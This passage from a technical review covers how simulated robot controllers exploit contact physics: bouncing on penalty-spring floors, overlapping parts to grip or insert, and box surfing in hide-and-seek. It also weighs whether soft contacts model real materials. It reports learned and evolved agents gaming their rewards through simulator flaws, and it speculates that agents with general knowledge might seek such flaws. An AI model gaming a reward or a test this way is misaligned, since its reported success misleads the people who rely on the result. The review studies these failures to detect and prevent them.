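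The robot had 12 motorised joints, each limited to 20 newton-metres of torque. An attempt lasted up to 10 seconds and ended early if the body dropped below 25 cm. The largest part of the reward was for moving forward at 1 m/s. Holding the body at a height of 45 cm and keeping it upright each had half that weight, and two very small terms rewarded gentle commands and slow joint movement. The reward had no term for overlap, contact force or time off the ground, so the robot could score well with any way of travelling that kept its body level and at the right height.

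The training algorithm, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), differentiates the simulation over a short stretch of motion and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. This keeps the slopes from growing out of control, as they tend to over long stretches with many contacts.

The penalty spring in the comparison was the barely damped one described earlier, with a stiffness of 12,000 N/m and damping of 3 N·s/m. Schwarke and colleagues took its force law from dFlex because earlier work with SHAC had used it. They compared it with a hard contact model, a hard contact model that also estimated the moment of impact within each step, and a smoothed hard contact model of their own design. They trained with each model five times, using different random seeds.

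Policies learned at a similar pace under all the contact models, but those trained with the penalty spring earned the highest reward. Their feet also sank deepest on average. These policies had learned to travel by jumping as if on a trampoline, and Schwarke and colleagues attribute the higher reward to this.

The floor's restitution makes that explanation easy to believe. It is about 0.99 assuming a load of 3 kg per foot, and stays between 0.98 and 0.99 for any load from 1 to 10 kg.

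In a hop 5 cm high, the robot lands at about 1 m/s with 1.5 J per foot, and the spring returns all but 0.04 J. On a floor without bounce, the legs would have to supply the full 1.5 J per foot at every hop, about 40 times as much. The robot is in the air for 0.2 seconds and covers 20 cm at the rewarded speed, while its legs need hardly move. The reward penalized joint speed, so moving the legs less earned slightly more. Schwarke and colleagues published only the total reward, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the smaller penalty, from a steadier forward speed or from something else.

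Nearly all of this energy was returned rather than created, though a small part may have come from numerical error due to the time step. With a 1 ms step and 3 kg per foot, a well-timed landing can gain at most 0.1% of its energy, which is negligible. With a 5 ms step, the limit is 2.6%, about as much as the damper removes, so a policy that timed every landing perfectly could have hopped with almost no work.

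Schwarke and colleagues measured the reward and the overlap but did not publish an account of the energy. They identified the trampoline effect from the motion in their videos. Odd motion alone would be weak evidence. For example, an earlier policy trained in a differentiable simulator moved by front flips, which don't require a springy floor. In this case, the deep overlap and weak damping also support the trampoline explanation.

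They also ran a trained policy with the hard contact in place of the spring, a test known as hard-contact replay. The robot lost its balance and fell after "a few time steps". That phrase must be loose, because a body needs 0.2 seconds to drop from 45 cm to the 25 cm limit, but the loss of balance clearly began with the first contacts.

A policy that falls on an unfamiliar floor may not have needed the bounce, since it could also have fallen because the new floor takes a foot's weight a few milliseconds sooner. The smoothed contact model is a partial control for this. It also differs from hard contact, because it lets the feet sink and pushes on them before they touch the floor, yet policies trained with it kept walking when the floor became hard. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to explain the fall.

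Schwarke and colleagues couldn't make the spring more accurate by stiffening it, because the slopes then grew until training broke down. A stiffer spring would have made the landings shallower, but it would not have removed the bounce. Raising the stiffness tenfold while keeping the damping at 3 lowers the damping ratio and raises the restitution from 0.988 to 0.996. The floor had too little damping, but strong damping causes false bounces of its own when the time steps are long.

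Policies trained on hard contact with SHAC sometimes put their feet in strange places and fell, probably because the abrupt forces gave misleading slopes. Estimating the moment of impact made the overlaps much shallower but improved the walking only a little. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an ordinary trial-and-error training algorithm, produced good gaits on the same hard floor. So researchers are most tempted to use a soft floor when they want to train with slopes. They had good reason to want slopes, since SHAC reached nearly the same final reward as PPO from far fewer samples.

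### A smooth floor without a spring

Schwarke and colleagues' own contact model starts from hard contact. The solver finds the impulse that would stop the foot, then multiplies it by a fraction that depends on the penetration depth $\delta$:

$$\sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa\,\delta)}.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ sets how sharply the floor's impulse rises as the foot moves down. With $\kappa = 100$ per metre, the floor applies half the impulse when the foot just touches, 73% when the foot is 10 mm deep, and 27% when it is still 10 mm above the ground. With $\kappa = 1000$, these distances shrink to 1 mm. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the model approaches hard contact. The curve imitates the average effect of random noise on hard contact, and that averaging is why trial-and-error methods can learn on a hard floor.

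This floor is in some ways as unrealistic as the spring, since it pushes on a foot in the air, but a policy cannot bounce on it. The floor can slow a single foot but cannot reverse it, because the impulse never exceeds the one that would stop it. A foot that is 10 mm deep and descending at 2 m/s, for example, loses 73% of its speed in one step and continues down at 0.54 m/s. Under load the foot creeps downwards, and none of the energy lost in sinking comes back. With a 5 ms step, a foot set down gently would sink roughly 9 mm during a 0.3-second stance at $\kappa = 100$ and less than 3 mm at $\kappa = 1000$.

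Policies trained on the smoothed floor walked with regular strides and kept walking in hard-contact replay, even those trained at $\kappa = 100$. Their reward was about the same as on the hard floor, so they did not get the extra reward that jumping had brought on the spring. Schwarke and colleagues expected the best results on hardware from a version in which $\kappa$ rises from 100 to 1000 during training, so that the policy finishes on a nearly hard floor.

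In *DiffSim2Real*, a workshop paper, the same group (Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues, 2024) put a policy trained this way on ANYmal D, a commercial four-legged robot, and it walked. They first checked their simulator by training policies in it with PPO and running them successfully in Isaac Sim. They then changed several things besides the contact: they simplified the robot's inertia, varied the simulated physics at random during training, combined two sets of rewards, and modelled the motors' limits with measured parameters. The result therefore shows that a smoothed floor is good enough for training a policy that walks on a real robot, but not how much the smoothing contributed to that success. They also trained only on flat ground and reported that the gaits did not yet surpass those from the best conventional training.

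Bagajo and colleagues also state that gaits learned on the penalty spring don't transfer to real hardware. Their evidence is the earlier replay in simulation, and they describe no trial of a trampoline-like policy on the physical robot.

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2025) confirm the result on a real quadruped, with no further training after simulation, in a fuller conference paper, *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation*. In the commentary to their video, published by Tech Briefs as *Differentiable Contact Unlocks Real-World Locomotion Control*, they add that the robot follows arbitrary speed commands and withstands outside disturbances, and that policies trained on the smoothed floor work on a hard one "without any noticeable difference".

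According to one published summary of the 2025 paper, policies trained on the penalty spring scored an average of 2,231 on their own floor and 325 when replayed on the hard one, while policies trained on the smoothed floor scored 2,255 on the hard one. If these figures are right, the policies in the later experiments came to depend on the spring even though it no longer brought extra reward. Training can settle on a bouncing gait because it reaches that gait first, even if the gait is no better than walking.

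Another way to get useful slopes without giving the controller a spring is to soften only the calculation of the slopes. Paulus and colleagues do this in DiffMJX, an extension of MuJoCo that also adapts the time step to keep stiff contacts accurate. On their project page, *Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients*, they explain that small forces act between separated bodies when the program calculates the slopes, but do not affect the simulated motion. A policy trained this way therefore cannot use those forces to move. Their example on the page fits a simulated cube to recordings of a real one thrown onto a table, which tests the physics rather than a walking policy.

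A controller can reasonably use a bounce if the spring that produces it exists in the real world. Animals and some robots store energy in elastic parts, and designers who fit robots with rigid feet give that up for simpler control. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet*, Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal (2026) trained eight walking policies in simulation, each for a different foot stiffness, to test whether springy feet save energy. These policies may learn to use the feet as Schwarke and colleagues' policies used the floor. An engineer can build feet to match the simulated ones, whereas the jumping policies of 2024 would have needed a springy floor wherever the robot went.

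### Evolved creatures

Evolutionary searches found and exploited contact errors long before anyone trained neural networks on graphics processors. Lehman and colleagues collected cases by asking researchers for stories, most of which had never been published. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and the people involved became co-authors. These first-hand accounts are good evidence that such exploits happened, but they can't show how often, because researchers were asked for surprises.

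In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. A small network of simulated neurons produced the torques at the joints, and body and controller evolved together. Sims first scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to get further. The physics was sound in this case, since falling turns a tall body's potential energy into speed. Sims prevented this by letting each body settle before scoring began.

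Then the creatures began to exploit real errors in the simulator, and some shot forward in the water by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator advanced the motion with a simple Euler method, whose errors grow with speed. If the method moves a part using its velocity from the start of the step, the energy of a part swinging freely at angular frequency $\omega$ is multiplied by $1 + \omega^2 h^2$ at each step of length $h$. With a 10 ms step, the gain is 0.25% per step at 5 radians per second and 25% at 50. Small, quick parts were therefore a far better source of false energy than large, slow ones, and this energy came from the arithmetic, without any contact.

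When Sims selected for jumping, creatures could exploit an error in the collision code. Bringing the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to an impossibly strong grasshopper. The error again created energy, since the jumps described were far beyond anything the creatures' joints could have produced.

Forces between two parts of one body come in equal and opposite pairs, which cannot lift the body's centre of mass, however strong they are. So the error behind the jump either produced unequal forces or drove the parts apart so hard that one of them pushed off the ground. The anecdote isn't detailed enough to tell which. If the forces were unequal, the simulator broke conservation of momentum as well as energy, and checking the body's total momentum would have revealed the error at once. Sims repaired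 the collision code, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the physics.

A later case is much closer to the bounces described in earlier sections. In work published in 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small elastic cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step automatically. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so a body with few cells got a long step.

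The search produced robots with only a few cells. Because the time step was long, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the overlap and pushed them up to correct it. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor, like a toy with a buzzing motor and slanted bristles.

The energy came from late detection, as in the virtual walls of haptics. Suppose the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, and a cell of mass $m$ arrives at speed $v$. At the first check it can be as much as $vh$ deep, and a spring compressed that far holds $\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$. Compared with the cell's kinetic energy, this is

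$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,(vh)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2} = \frac{h^2k}{m},$$

which is the number $s$ that limits how much energy a bounce can gain. Doubling the time step quadruples it. In most robot training the step is fixed, and a controller can only choose the moment of landing. Cheney's robots could change the step itself, because their number of cells decided it.

Cheney and colleagues made three repairs. They increased the damping at the ground, which removes energy from each rebound. They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the bodies that got the longest time steps. They also changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank less. Lehman and colleagues report the repairs together, so their account does not show which mattered most. It also includes no measurement of the energy. The explanation is based on knowledge of the code and on the recorded motion,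 and it agrees with the formula's prediction.

The collection includes one more case of movement, from the development of NERO, a video game in which players train robot soldiers that evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and after they fixed it, the robots walked around the walls. In a game engine, the upward force on a climbing robot could come from friction or from the correction of an overlap. Lehman and colleagues do not identify the force, so this may not be a case of a contact push, although the robots almost certainly gained energy they should not have had.

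### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues at OpenAI are the best-known example of learned controllers that use a simulator's physics in unplanned ways. In the game, which ran in MuJoCo, one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved through randomly generated rooms with boxes and ramps that they could grab and lock in place. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

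After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last development, but the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter.

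Baker and colleagues attribute this "box surfing" to how they programmed movement. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it is off the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds on to it drags the box along. A person on a real box can't do that, because the feet that push the person forward push the box back. Box surfing is a simulator exploit, but its energy came from the agent's movement command. The contact between agent and box only held the agent up and didn't return or create energy.

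The evidence for box surfing is better than for most exploits. Baker and colleagues repeated the training three times and tracked how far the boxes moved, which rose slightly when surfing began. They also measured the hiders' response, which was to lock every box before building a shelter. Surfing appeared only in versions of the game with randomly placed walls. In versions without them, the agents went through at most four stages of strategy. Random variation in training is a common way to keep controllers from depending on a simulator's quirks, but here the agents discovered a quirk while training with it.

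OpenAI also reported that some hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, which left the seekers no way over a wall. MuJoCo's soft contacts could plausibly explain this. An object that hits a wall at 2 m/s with default settings sinks 15 mm into it, and a faster one sinks deeper. Once an object is more than halfway through a thin wall, the shortest way out is through the far side, and the engine may push it there. The agents' own pulling could have supplied all the energy for this, and whether the contacts added any is unknown.

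In the main game, agents lost ten points if they strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version, they also lost reward for taking an object outside the arena. The designers used these penalties to discourage unwanted exits without changing the physics. This works for a visible and well-defined act such as leaving the arena. To penalise agents for gaining energy from the floor, someone would first have to measure that energy.

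*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to the game with one hider and one seeker, who took turns and saw the scene through images from a neural renderer. The agents started with general knowledge and kept written notes on what had worked, so they didn't have to learn everything by trial and error. They soon used ramps much as the 2019 agents had. In one recorded game, a seeker moved its ramp closer to the wall after a failed attempt and tried again. Agents that need so few attempts should come across fewer extremely rare accidents than agents that play hundreds of millions of games. They may still find flaws that occur at every contact, and an agent with general knowledge of physics engines might look for them.

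## How have controllers used overlap to balance, grip or fit parts together?

Overlap can help a controller even when the contact returns no energy. A foot that sinks into the floor touches it over a larger area, a finger that sinks into an object can hold it when it would otherwise drop, and a peg that can sink into the wall of a hole has more room than a real peg. The evidence is strongest for insertion, where researchers have measured learned controllers that finish with the parts overlapping. For gripping, there are only a few observed faults and some remarks in papers, and for balance there is little evidence beyond the mechanical argument.

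### Standing on a sunken foot

A robot foot with a sole curved like the runner of a rocking chair, with a radius $R$ of 30 cm, touches a hard floor along a single line. If the foot sinks to a depth $\delta$, the contact is about $2\sqrt{2R\delta}$ long, which is 22 mm at a depth of 0.2 mm and 108 mm at 4.9 mm, the resting overlap of a very soft MuJoCo contact. The floor can push anywhere along that length, so the ankle can correct a bigger lean without rolling the foot. This works only if the engine generates several contact points, and a foot modelled as one sphere usually gets a single point at any depth.

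A flat sole gains less from overlap, because a hard floor already supports all of it. Overlap helps when the foot tilts or trembles. If a flat foot 20 cm long rests 0.2 mm deep in the floor, one edge loses contact at a tilt of about 0.1°. At a depth of 5 mm, the foot can tilt by almost 3° with all four corners still loaded, and it can rise by nearly 5 mm before it loses contact and therefore friction.

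Neither effect has yet been shown in a trained controller. The jumping policies that fell when replayed with hard contacts are weak evidence, because they depended on a bounce and their task was not to stand still.

### Recordings that already contain overlap

Many humanoid and hand controllers learn by imitating a recorded person. Software first converts the recording into joint angles for the robot, a step called motion retargeting. The robot's limbs have different proportions from the person's, so a foot can end up under the floor or a finger inside an object. The result is a reference motion, made without simulating physics, that a policy then learns to follow in a simulator.

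For feet, studies have found that overlap in the reference motions hurts training. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) compared humanoid policies trained on motions from different conversion methods. The policies could follow most motions whatever the method, but in a few cases faults in the reference made learning harder or impossible. The faults to avoid were feet below the floor, body parts inside one another, and sudden jumps in speed. *OmniRetarget* (2025) measured how long and how deeply the robot overlapped objects and terrain in its references. Policies trained on its cleaner references did more than 10% better than those trained on references from competing methods. Its references also had less foot skating and kept contacts better, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing overlap.

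Removing the overlap can create a different fault. According to *ReActor* (2026), OmniRetarget corrects the height of the motion in every frame while holding the feet to an estimated pattern of contacts. When these aims conflict, the feet float above the ground. *The Last Mile to Production Readiness* (2026) leaves the overlap in the reference and relaxes the tracking. It subtracts three times the penetration depth from the position error, so where the recording overlaps by 2 cm, the policy can be 6 cm off without penalty.

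Hands have the same problem on a smaller scale. If three finger joints 100, 55 and 25 mm from the fingertip are each bent 3° too far, the fingertip is about 9 mm out of place, but a score based on joint angles would still look good. Overlap also comes from the recordings. Abuelsamen reports that the human grasps in GRAB, a widely used dataset, overlap their objects by 3.25 mm on average, and that the contact labels in another dataset, ARCTIC, include points of the hand that have gone through the surface.

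Rewarding a policy for following a reference that contains overlap can encourage the policy to overlap too. If the recorded fingertip is 3 mm inside a cup, a policy with a hard contact stops at the surface and is 3 mm off. With a penalty spring of 1,000 N/m, it can remove the error by squeezing with 3 N. This mechanism, too, has not yet been shown in a trained controller, and few experiments could have revealed it. Abuelsamen reviewed eight methods that track a human hand on an object, and none of them measured overlap while the trained policy was running. Of these, DexTrack measures overlap depth only in its input recordings, and presents tolerance of severe overlap there as a sign of robustness.

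TopoRetarget, which limits overlap during the conversion with a soft tolerance of 1 mm, provides the clearest measurement for hands. Policies trained on its references succeeded in 87.5% of its pen-spinning tests, compared with 46.9% for the best alternative. These results show a benefit from cleaner references, but TopoRetarget did not measure the depth of overlap again when the policies ran, so the fingers may still have sunk into the pen.

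### Holding an object from inside

In a steady hold, sinking a fingertip deeper into an object does not by itself strengthen the grip, because the contact pushes the fingertip out exactly as hard as the motor pushes it in. A motor that presses with 5 N sinks the fingertip 5 mm into a contact with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 0.5 mm into one with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. The normal force is 5 N in both cases, so with a friction coefficient of 0.8 the contact can resist 4 N of sideways load. A hand that squeezes deeper does get more friction, but only because its motors push harder, and a real hand would get the same friction from the same force.

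A real fingertip on the side of a smooth box can hold it up only by friction. If a simulated fingertip sinks into the box, the simulator may apply contact forces in several directions, some of which support the weight directly, as a hook would. Whether this happens depends on the collision routine. A rounded finger pressed into the flat face of a box usually produces a single force straight out of the face, whereas a detailed hand mesh inside a curved object can touch it on many sides.

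D-Grasp, a 2022 paper on a method for simulated human hands, warns in a passage that Abuelsamen quotes that when reference grasps overlap deeply, "the objects can become entangled within the hand mesh" and cannot fall, which can raise the success rate. For poses that its own policy reached, the paper reports zero overlap inside the simulator, but some overlap when computed afterwards from a single frame with more detailed meshes than the simulator used.

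In a handover task that Abuelsamen describes, one simulated hand held an object still while a trained policy controlled the hand that took it. The policy reportedly succeeded in 94% of 100 episodes with a short prism. Those successes include episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the giver's hand. It is unclear how many such episodes there were, or whether the policy had learned to cause them.

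Overlap can also keep a gripper from letting go of an object. In *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a simulated two-jaw gripper picked up a cup with walls 2 mm thick and tried to put it down nearby. In Bullet, one jaw went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to it when the gripper opened. With the same motor commands, the paper's own simulator moved the cup without overlap, even at ten times the force. This is an observed case, but the motion was programmed rather than learned. A score based only on whether the cup left the table would have counted Bullet's grip as a success.

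Zhou and colleagues looked for the same fault in learned policies on RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on PhysX. They flagged an episode if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. They watched 20 of these, and in 10 the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. In one, a drill hung from a single finger of a fully open gripper. If half of all the flagged episodes had the fault, the total would be about 90, but a sample of 20 makes this estimate very uncertain.

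The sticking did not help the policies. Without the flagged episodes, one policy's success rate rises from 28.1% to 29.2% and the other's from 8.8% to 9.1%. Both policies are general robot models adapted to DROID, a collection of demonstrations on real robots, so they probably ran into the fault without having learned to use it. Zhou and colleagues have not found its cause.

Deep overlap does not guarantee a firm hold. BimanGrasp, a method that computes two-handed grasps, rejects any grasp with more than 1.5 mm of total overlap, and 54% of its grasps succeeded in Isaac Gym. According to Abuelsamen, another group tested the same grasps in MuJoCo with a lower friction coefficient. About half as many succeeded, although the overlap was more than a centimetre. The change in friction makes the effect of the overlap hard to isolate, but the overlap clearly did not prevent the drop in success.

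### Pegs, holes and stacks

A real peg can jam if it enters a hole at an angle. Its lower edge touches one side of the hole while the rim of the hole touches its other side. Let the hole have width $D$ and let one contact be a depth $l$ below the other. If

$$l < \mu D,$$

the forces at the two contacts can point straight at each other and cancel, and pushing harder may not free the peg. For a 16 mm hole and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3, the danger zone is the first 4.8 mm.

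The peg touches at both points when it tilts by about the clearance divided by $l$. With a clearance of 0.5 mm and a depth of 4 mm, that is 7°. If the simulated walls yield by 0.5 mm on each side, the hole behaves as if its clearance were 1.5 mm, so the peg can tilt about three times as far and still go in. Overlaps this large are common. When Borse and colleagues dropped piles of objects about 5 cm wide onto a box, with no controller involved, the average overlap in the GPU version of MuJoCo was 1.7 mm, more than three times the 0.5 mm clearance.

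*Physical AI* warns that in tight insertions and stacking, a soft contact can let a simulated part slide into place where the real part would bind. A simulator can also count an insertion as successful because it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* supports neither claim with an experiment.

Chen and colleagues measured the use of overlap in a fitting task. They trained one policy in Bullet and one in their own simulator, Midas, to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with a radius of 40 mm. Midas prevents overlap by adding an energy that rises steeply as two surfaces approach and by checking the path of each movement for collisions. Each policy observed only the cylinder's position and commanded its velocity. The reward combined a term for downward speed inside the container with a bonus for reaching the target depth, which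 was larger the sooner the policy got there. It included no penalty for overlap.

After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded more than 90% of the time and the Bullet policy about 75%. After 30 rounds, Chen and colleagues tested each policy 200 times and plotted where the inserted cylinders ended up. A cylinder more than 5 mm off centre must overlap the wall. None of the Midas cylinders was that far off centre, but 95% of the Bullet ones were, so the Bullet policy had learned to finish the task with the cylinder overlapping the wall.

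This is good evidence that a learned controller's successes involved overlap, but weaker evidence that the controller needed it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the Bullet policy could still insert the cylinder in Midas. They also inferred the overlap from positions, which doesn't rule out that Bullet's collision shape for the container differed from the true one.

In a harder version with a clearance of 1 mm, the Midas policy succeeded in 85 of 100 tests and the Bullet policy in 2. Bullet probably made this task too hard, because it keeps a 1 mm collision margin around objects that Chen and colleagues describe as impossible to adjust. In a separate test with a programmed gripper, a 9 mm beam would not go into a 10 mm notch in Bullet, although a 5 mm beam did. Bullet can therefore block an insertion that should work, as well as allow one that ends inside the wall.

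Stacking has no comparable case of a policy benefiting from overlap, and measurements suggest that overlap does harm. Zhou and colleagues fixed the collision threshold that had made PhysX report nonexistent overlaps, then had a robot stack three bowls. One policy's successes rose from 15 to 19 in 20 attempts, and another's from 18 to 20. Real overlap at the start of a task seems to matter less. In the LIBERO benchmark, which runs on MuJoCo, 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes have objects inside the floor or table, some by as much as 37.7 mm. The objects came to rest before a policy acted, and it succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began with overlap and 94.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

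### Training against overlap

In the best experiment, penalizing overlap raised the success rate. It should have lowered the rate if overlap made the task easier. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot arm to insert pegs into holes with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. In each episode, the program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and recorded the greatest depth $d$ that any of them reached inside the part with the hole.

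They used this number in two ways. A filter discarded the return, the total reward of an episode, if $d$ exceeded 1 mm, so the policy learned nothing from that attempt. A weight multiplied the return by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a chosen length. If $\epsilon$ were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.5 mm would reduce the return to 54% of its value.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions, with 5,000 test attempts for each. The versions with only the filter, only the weight or neither succeeded in less than 40% of attempts, even when insertions with any amount of overlap counted. The version with both succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6%, depending on how much overlap a success could have. The range is narrow because almost all these insertions had less than 0.5 mm of overlap.

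Allowing overlap therefore did not give the policy an easy way into the hole, likely because deep overlaps produce large, erratic forces, and returns from such episodes are a poor guide to what works. It is harder to explain why each measure failed alone. The five random seeds applied to the tests, so they do not show how much the result would change if training were repeated. Policies trained with the full method succeeded in 83% to 99% of 600 attempts on a real robot, but these trials did not isolate the effect of the overlap measures.

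Penalties of this kind are rare for hands, but the grasping reward in *DexRepNet++* (2026) subtracts points when the hand sinks into the object or the table. It also adds points for approaching, lifting and delivering the object. The policy starts by imitating grasps from GRAB, so it has to unlearn some of the overlap in those demonstrations. The reward for turning an object in the hand has no overlap penalty. Success rates for the complete method cannot show what the penalty contributed.

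A penalty on depth also works differently in grasping than in insertion. A well-aligned peg can go in while barely touching the hole, but a hand has to press on an object to hold it, and in a soft contact every press causes overlap. The penalty therefore partly discourages grip force. If the penalty is proportional to depth, the 5 N grip from the earlier example is penalized ten times as much on a spring of 1,000 N/m as on one of 10,000 N/m. A penalty weight that removes unnecessary squeezing in one simulator could make the hand drop the object in another.

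## Are soft contacts an error or a better model of real materials?

The rubber sole of a walking robot flattens under load, and a rubber fingertip dents around whatever it holds, so some of the overlap between bodies in a simulator can represent real deformation. How much depends on the materials and the contact settings, and simulator developers disagree about whether the usual settings describe any real material.

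### The argument for softness

MuJoCo's developers make the fullest case for soft contact in the manual. They regard soft and hard contact as two approximations to reality, rather than soft contact as a degraded version of hard contact, because every material deforms and engineers usually build robots with soft contact surfaces.

MuJoCo's developers use the same argument to answer the common objection that its contacts violate the Signorini condition, under which a surface can't push on a body that is already moving away from it. A real rubber mat does this too, because it keeps pushing while it springs back. A block shoved sideways on a soft mat should also rise a little as it starts to slide, as it does in MuJoCo. The developers call such effects undesirable but numerically small, and say they have little practical relevance because the objection assumes perfectly hard surfaces.

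They don't defend every soft model. A plain penalty spring computes its force from penetration depth and speed alone, ignoring gravity and the motors, so it is always correcting an error from the previous step. They blame this for its instability. They also want a soft model to have enough adjustable settings for users to fit it to different materials.

Soft contact also has a theoretical advantage. With perfectly hard contact, Coulomb friction is not always well defined in continuous time, a problem known as Painlevé's paradox. With several simultaneous hard contacts, a simulation can converge to different motions as its time step shrinks, depending on how the limit is taken. MuJoCo's standard contact model is defined in continuous time, so its simulations have a definite motion to converge to.

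Soft contacts help methods that learn from gradients. Paulus and colleagues bounced a simulated point off a surface and computed how its final height depended on its starting height. With an ideal elastic collision, the gradient had the wrong sign no matter how short the time step was. With a soft contact, the error shrank as the time step got shorter. But stiff contacts needed impractically short steps for accurate gradients, so the researchers adapted the step size instead.

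A soft contact can also make a body less likely to be thrown out of place when it starts in a bad position. Zhou and colleagues placed a can at the same 300 resting poses in two engines. PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can out of place in 91% of them, and MuJoCo's default contact did so in 5%. Shortening MuJoCo's time constant from 20 ms to 8 ms raised its rate to 42%.

### What relaxed contact changes

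The compliance of a real contact is a property of the materials, but MuJoCo sets it as a small fraction of how readily the contact point accelerates under a force, so a heavier body gets a stiffer contact. Le Lidec and colleagues see no physical justification for this and call it a numerical trick that makes the equations easier to solve.

Because of this scaling, a heavy robot and a light block sink equally deep into MuJoCo's default floor, though they wouldn't on a rubber mat. A user can still fit the settings to one robot on one floor, but the default values don't describe a material.

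To compare contact models fairly, Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the solvers of several engines in one program. One solver used the relaxed, convex model that MuJoCo shares with Drake, a simulator built for robotics. Another solved the full hard-contact equations with Coulomb friction. They first simulated a cube sliding across a flat floor, where they could calculate the correct energy loss by hand. Under the relaxed model, the cube began to bounce and its energy clearly deviated from the correct curve. With the full equations, the energy matched the curve closely. Results with the contact model of RaiSim, another robotics engine, fell between the two.

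They then dragged a 1 kg cube with a force that grew from 0 to 20 newtons over one second, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. Under the relaxed model, the cube slid above the floor, at a height proportional to the time step. After one second it should be moving at about 6.5 m/s, so with a 1 ms step the formula given earlier puts it 2.6 mm above the floor. Le Lidec and colleagues note that such speeds are high for a robot and that shorter steps reduce the gap.

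Softness also changed the friction forces. In one simulation, Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, was pushed sideways while it stood still. With compliance in the sideways direction, its feet oscillated when they should have stuck. But compliance also removed a fault of some hard-contact solvers, which can make a robot's feet strain against one another without affecting its motion.

Soft friction can also make a task harder than it should be. In a test from *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently. In MuJoCo, the arm dropped the object in all 90 trials with the ordinary integrators, and the Noslip pass prevented only four of those drops. The arm held on in all 90 trials in the paper's own strict-contact simulator, and in 60 each in Isaac Sim and Genesis. Genesis follows MuJoCo's contact convention, so softness alone can't explain the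 drops. The test didn't include a real arm, so we don't know how many objects a real gripper would have held.

For walking, the contact model mattered only on difficult ground. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the Solo-12 robot with a controller that plans a short way ahead and replans continually. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with 10 cm roughness and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the relaxed model and RaiSim's model soon produced speeds that differed from those under the full equations. The solver for the full equations sometimes failed to converge on this ground, so even the reference was imperfect.

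All these experiments measure departures from ideal hard contact, and MuJoCo's developers readily admit that their model departs from it. The dependence on the time step is harder to defend, because how high a real material slides does not depend on how often a computer updates.

Carpentier and colleagues also weaken the defence. Their solver handles rigid and compliant contacts without the relaxation, and the user supplies compliance as a physical property. A simulator can therefore have soft surfaces without making sliding objects float. The solver was competitive with existing methods on simple problems and better on complex ones.

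### Measured impacts

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) is the best-known comparison of simulators with real impacts. It used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and 22 jump landings by the two-legged robot Cassie. For each simulator, an optimiser searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recordings.

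The cube simulations ran at 1,480 steps per second, and shorter steps did not improve the predictions. The errors are averages over the recorded motion.

| Simulator | Position error, share of cube width | Rotation error | Fitted friction (measured 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

An error of one or two centimetres is small for a tumbling cube, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that the simulators reproduce most of the motion. But the fitted friction is about half the measured value in Drake and twice the measured value in Bullet. Friction was evidently compensating for other errors in the contact model, so even with a good fit, these values cannot be taken as properties of acrylic and wood.

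The simulators reproduced rebound poorly. The real cube had a restitution of about 0.125, a value that an earlier study had obtained by fitting. In Drake and Bullet the cube bounced too little, so it sometimes slid where the real one hopped and landed on another face. In MuJoCo it bounced more, with softer impacts and deeper overlap. MuJoCo's fitted stiffness of 3,300 and damping of 45 give a damping ratio of 0.39. By the restitution formula for a contact that can only push, a simple block with that ratio would keep about 0.37 of its landing speed, about three times the real cube's value. A block that landed at 2 m/s would sink about 21 mm, far more than real acrylic and wood would deform.

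Acosta and colleagues could remove the extra bounce from a single toss by tuning MuJoCo's parameters, but no setting improved its average performance over all the tosses. They attribute this to the way friction and normal contact interact in MuJoCo, which makes each impact last too long and lose energy too slowly.

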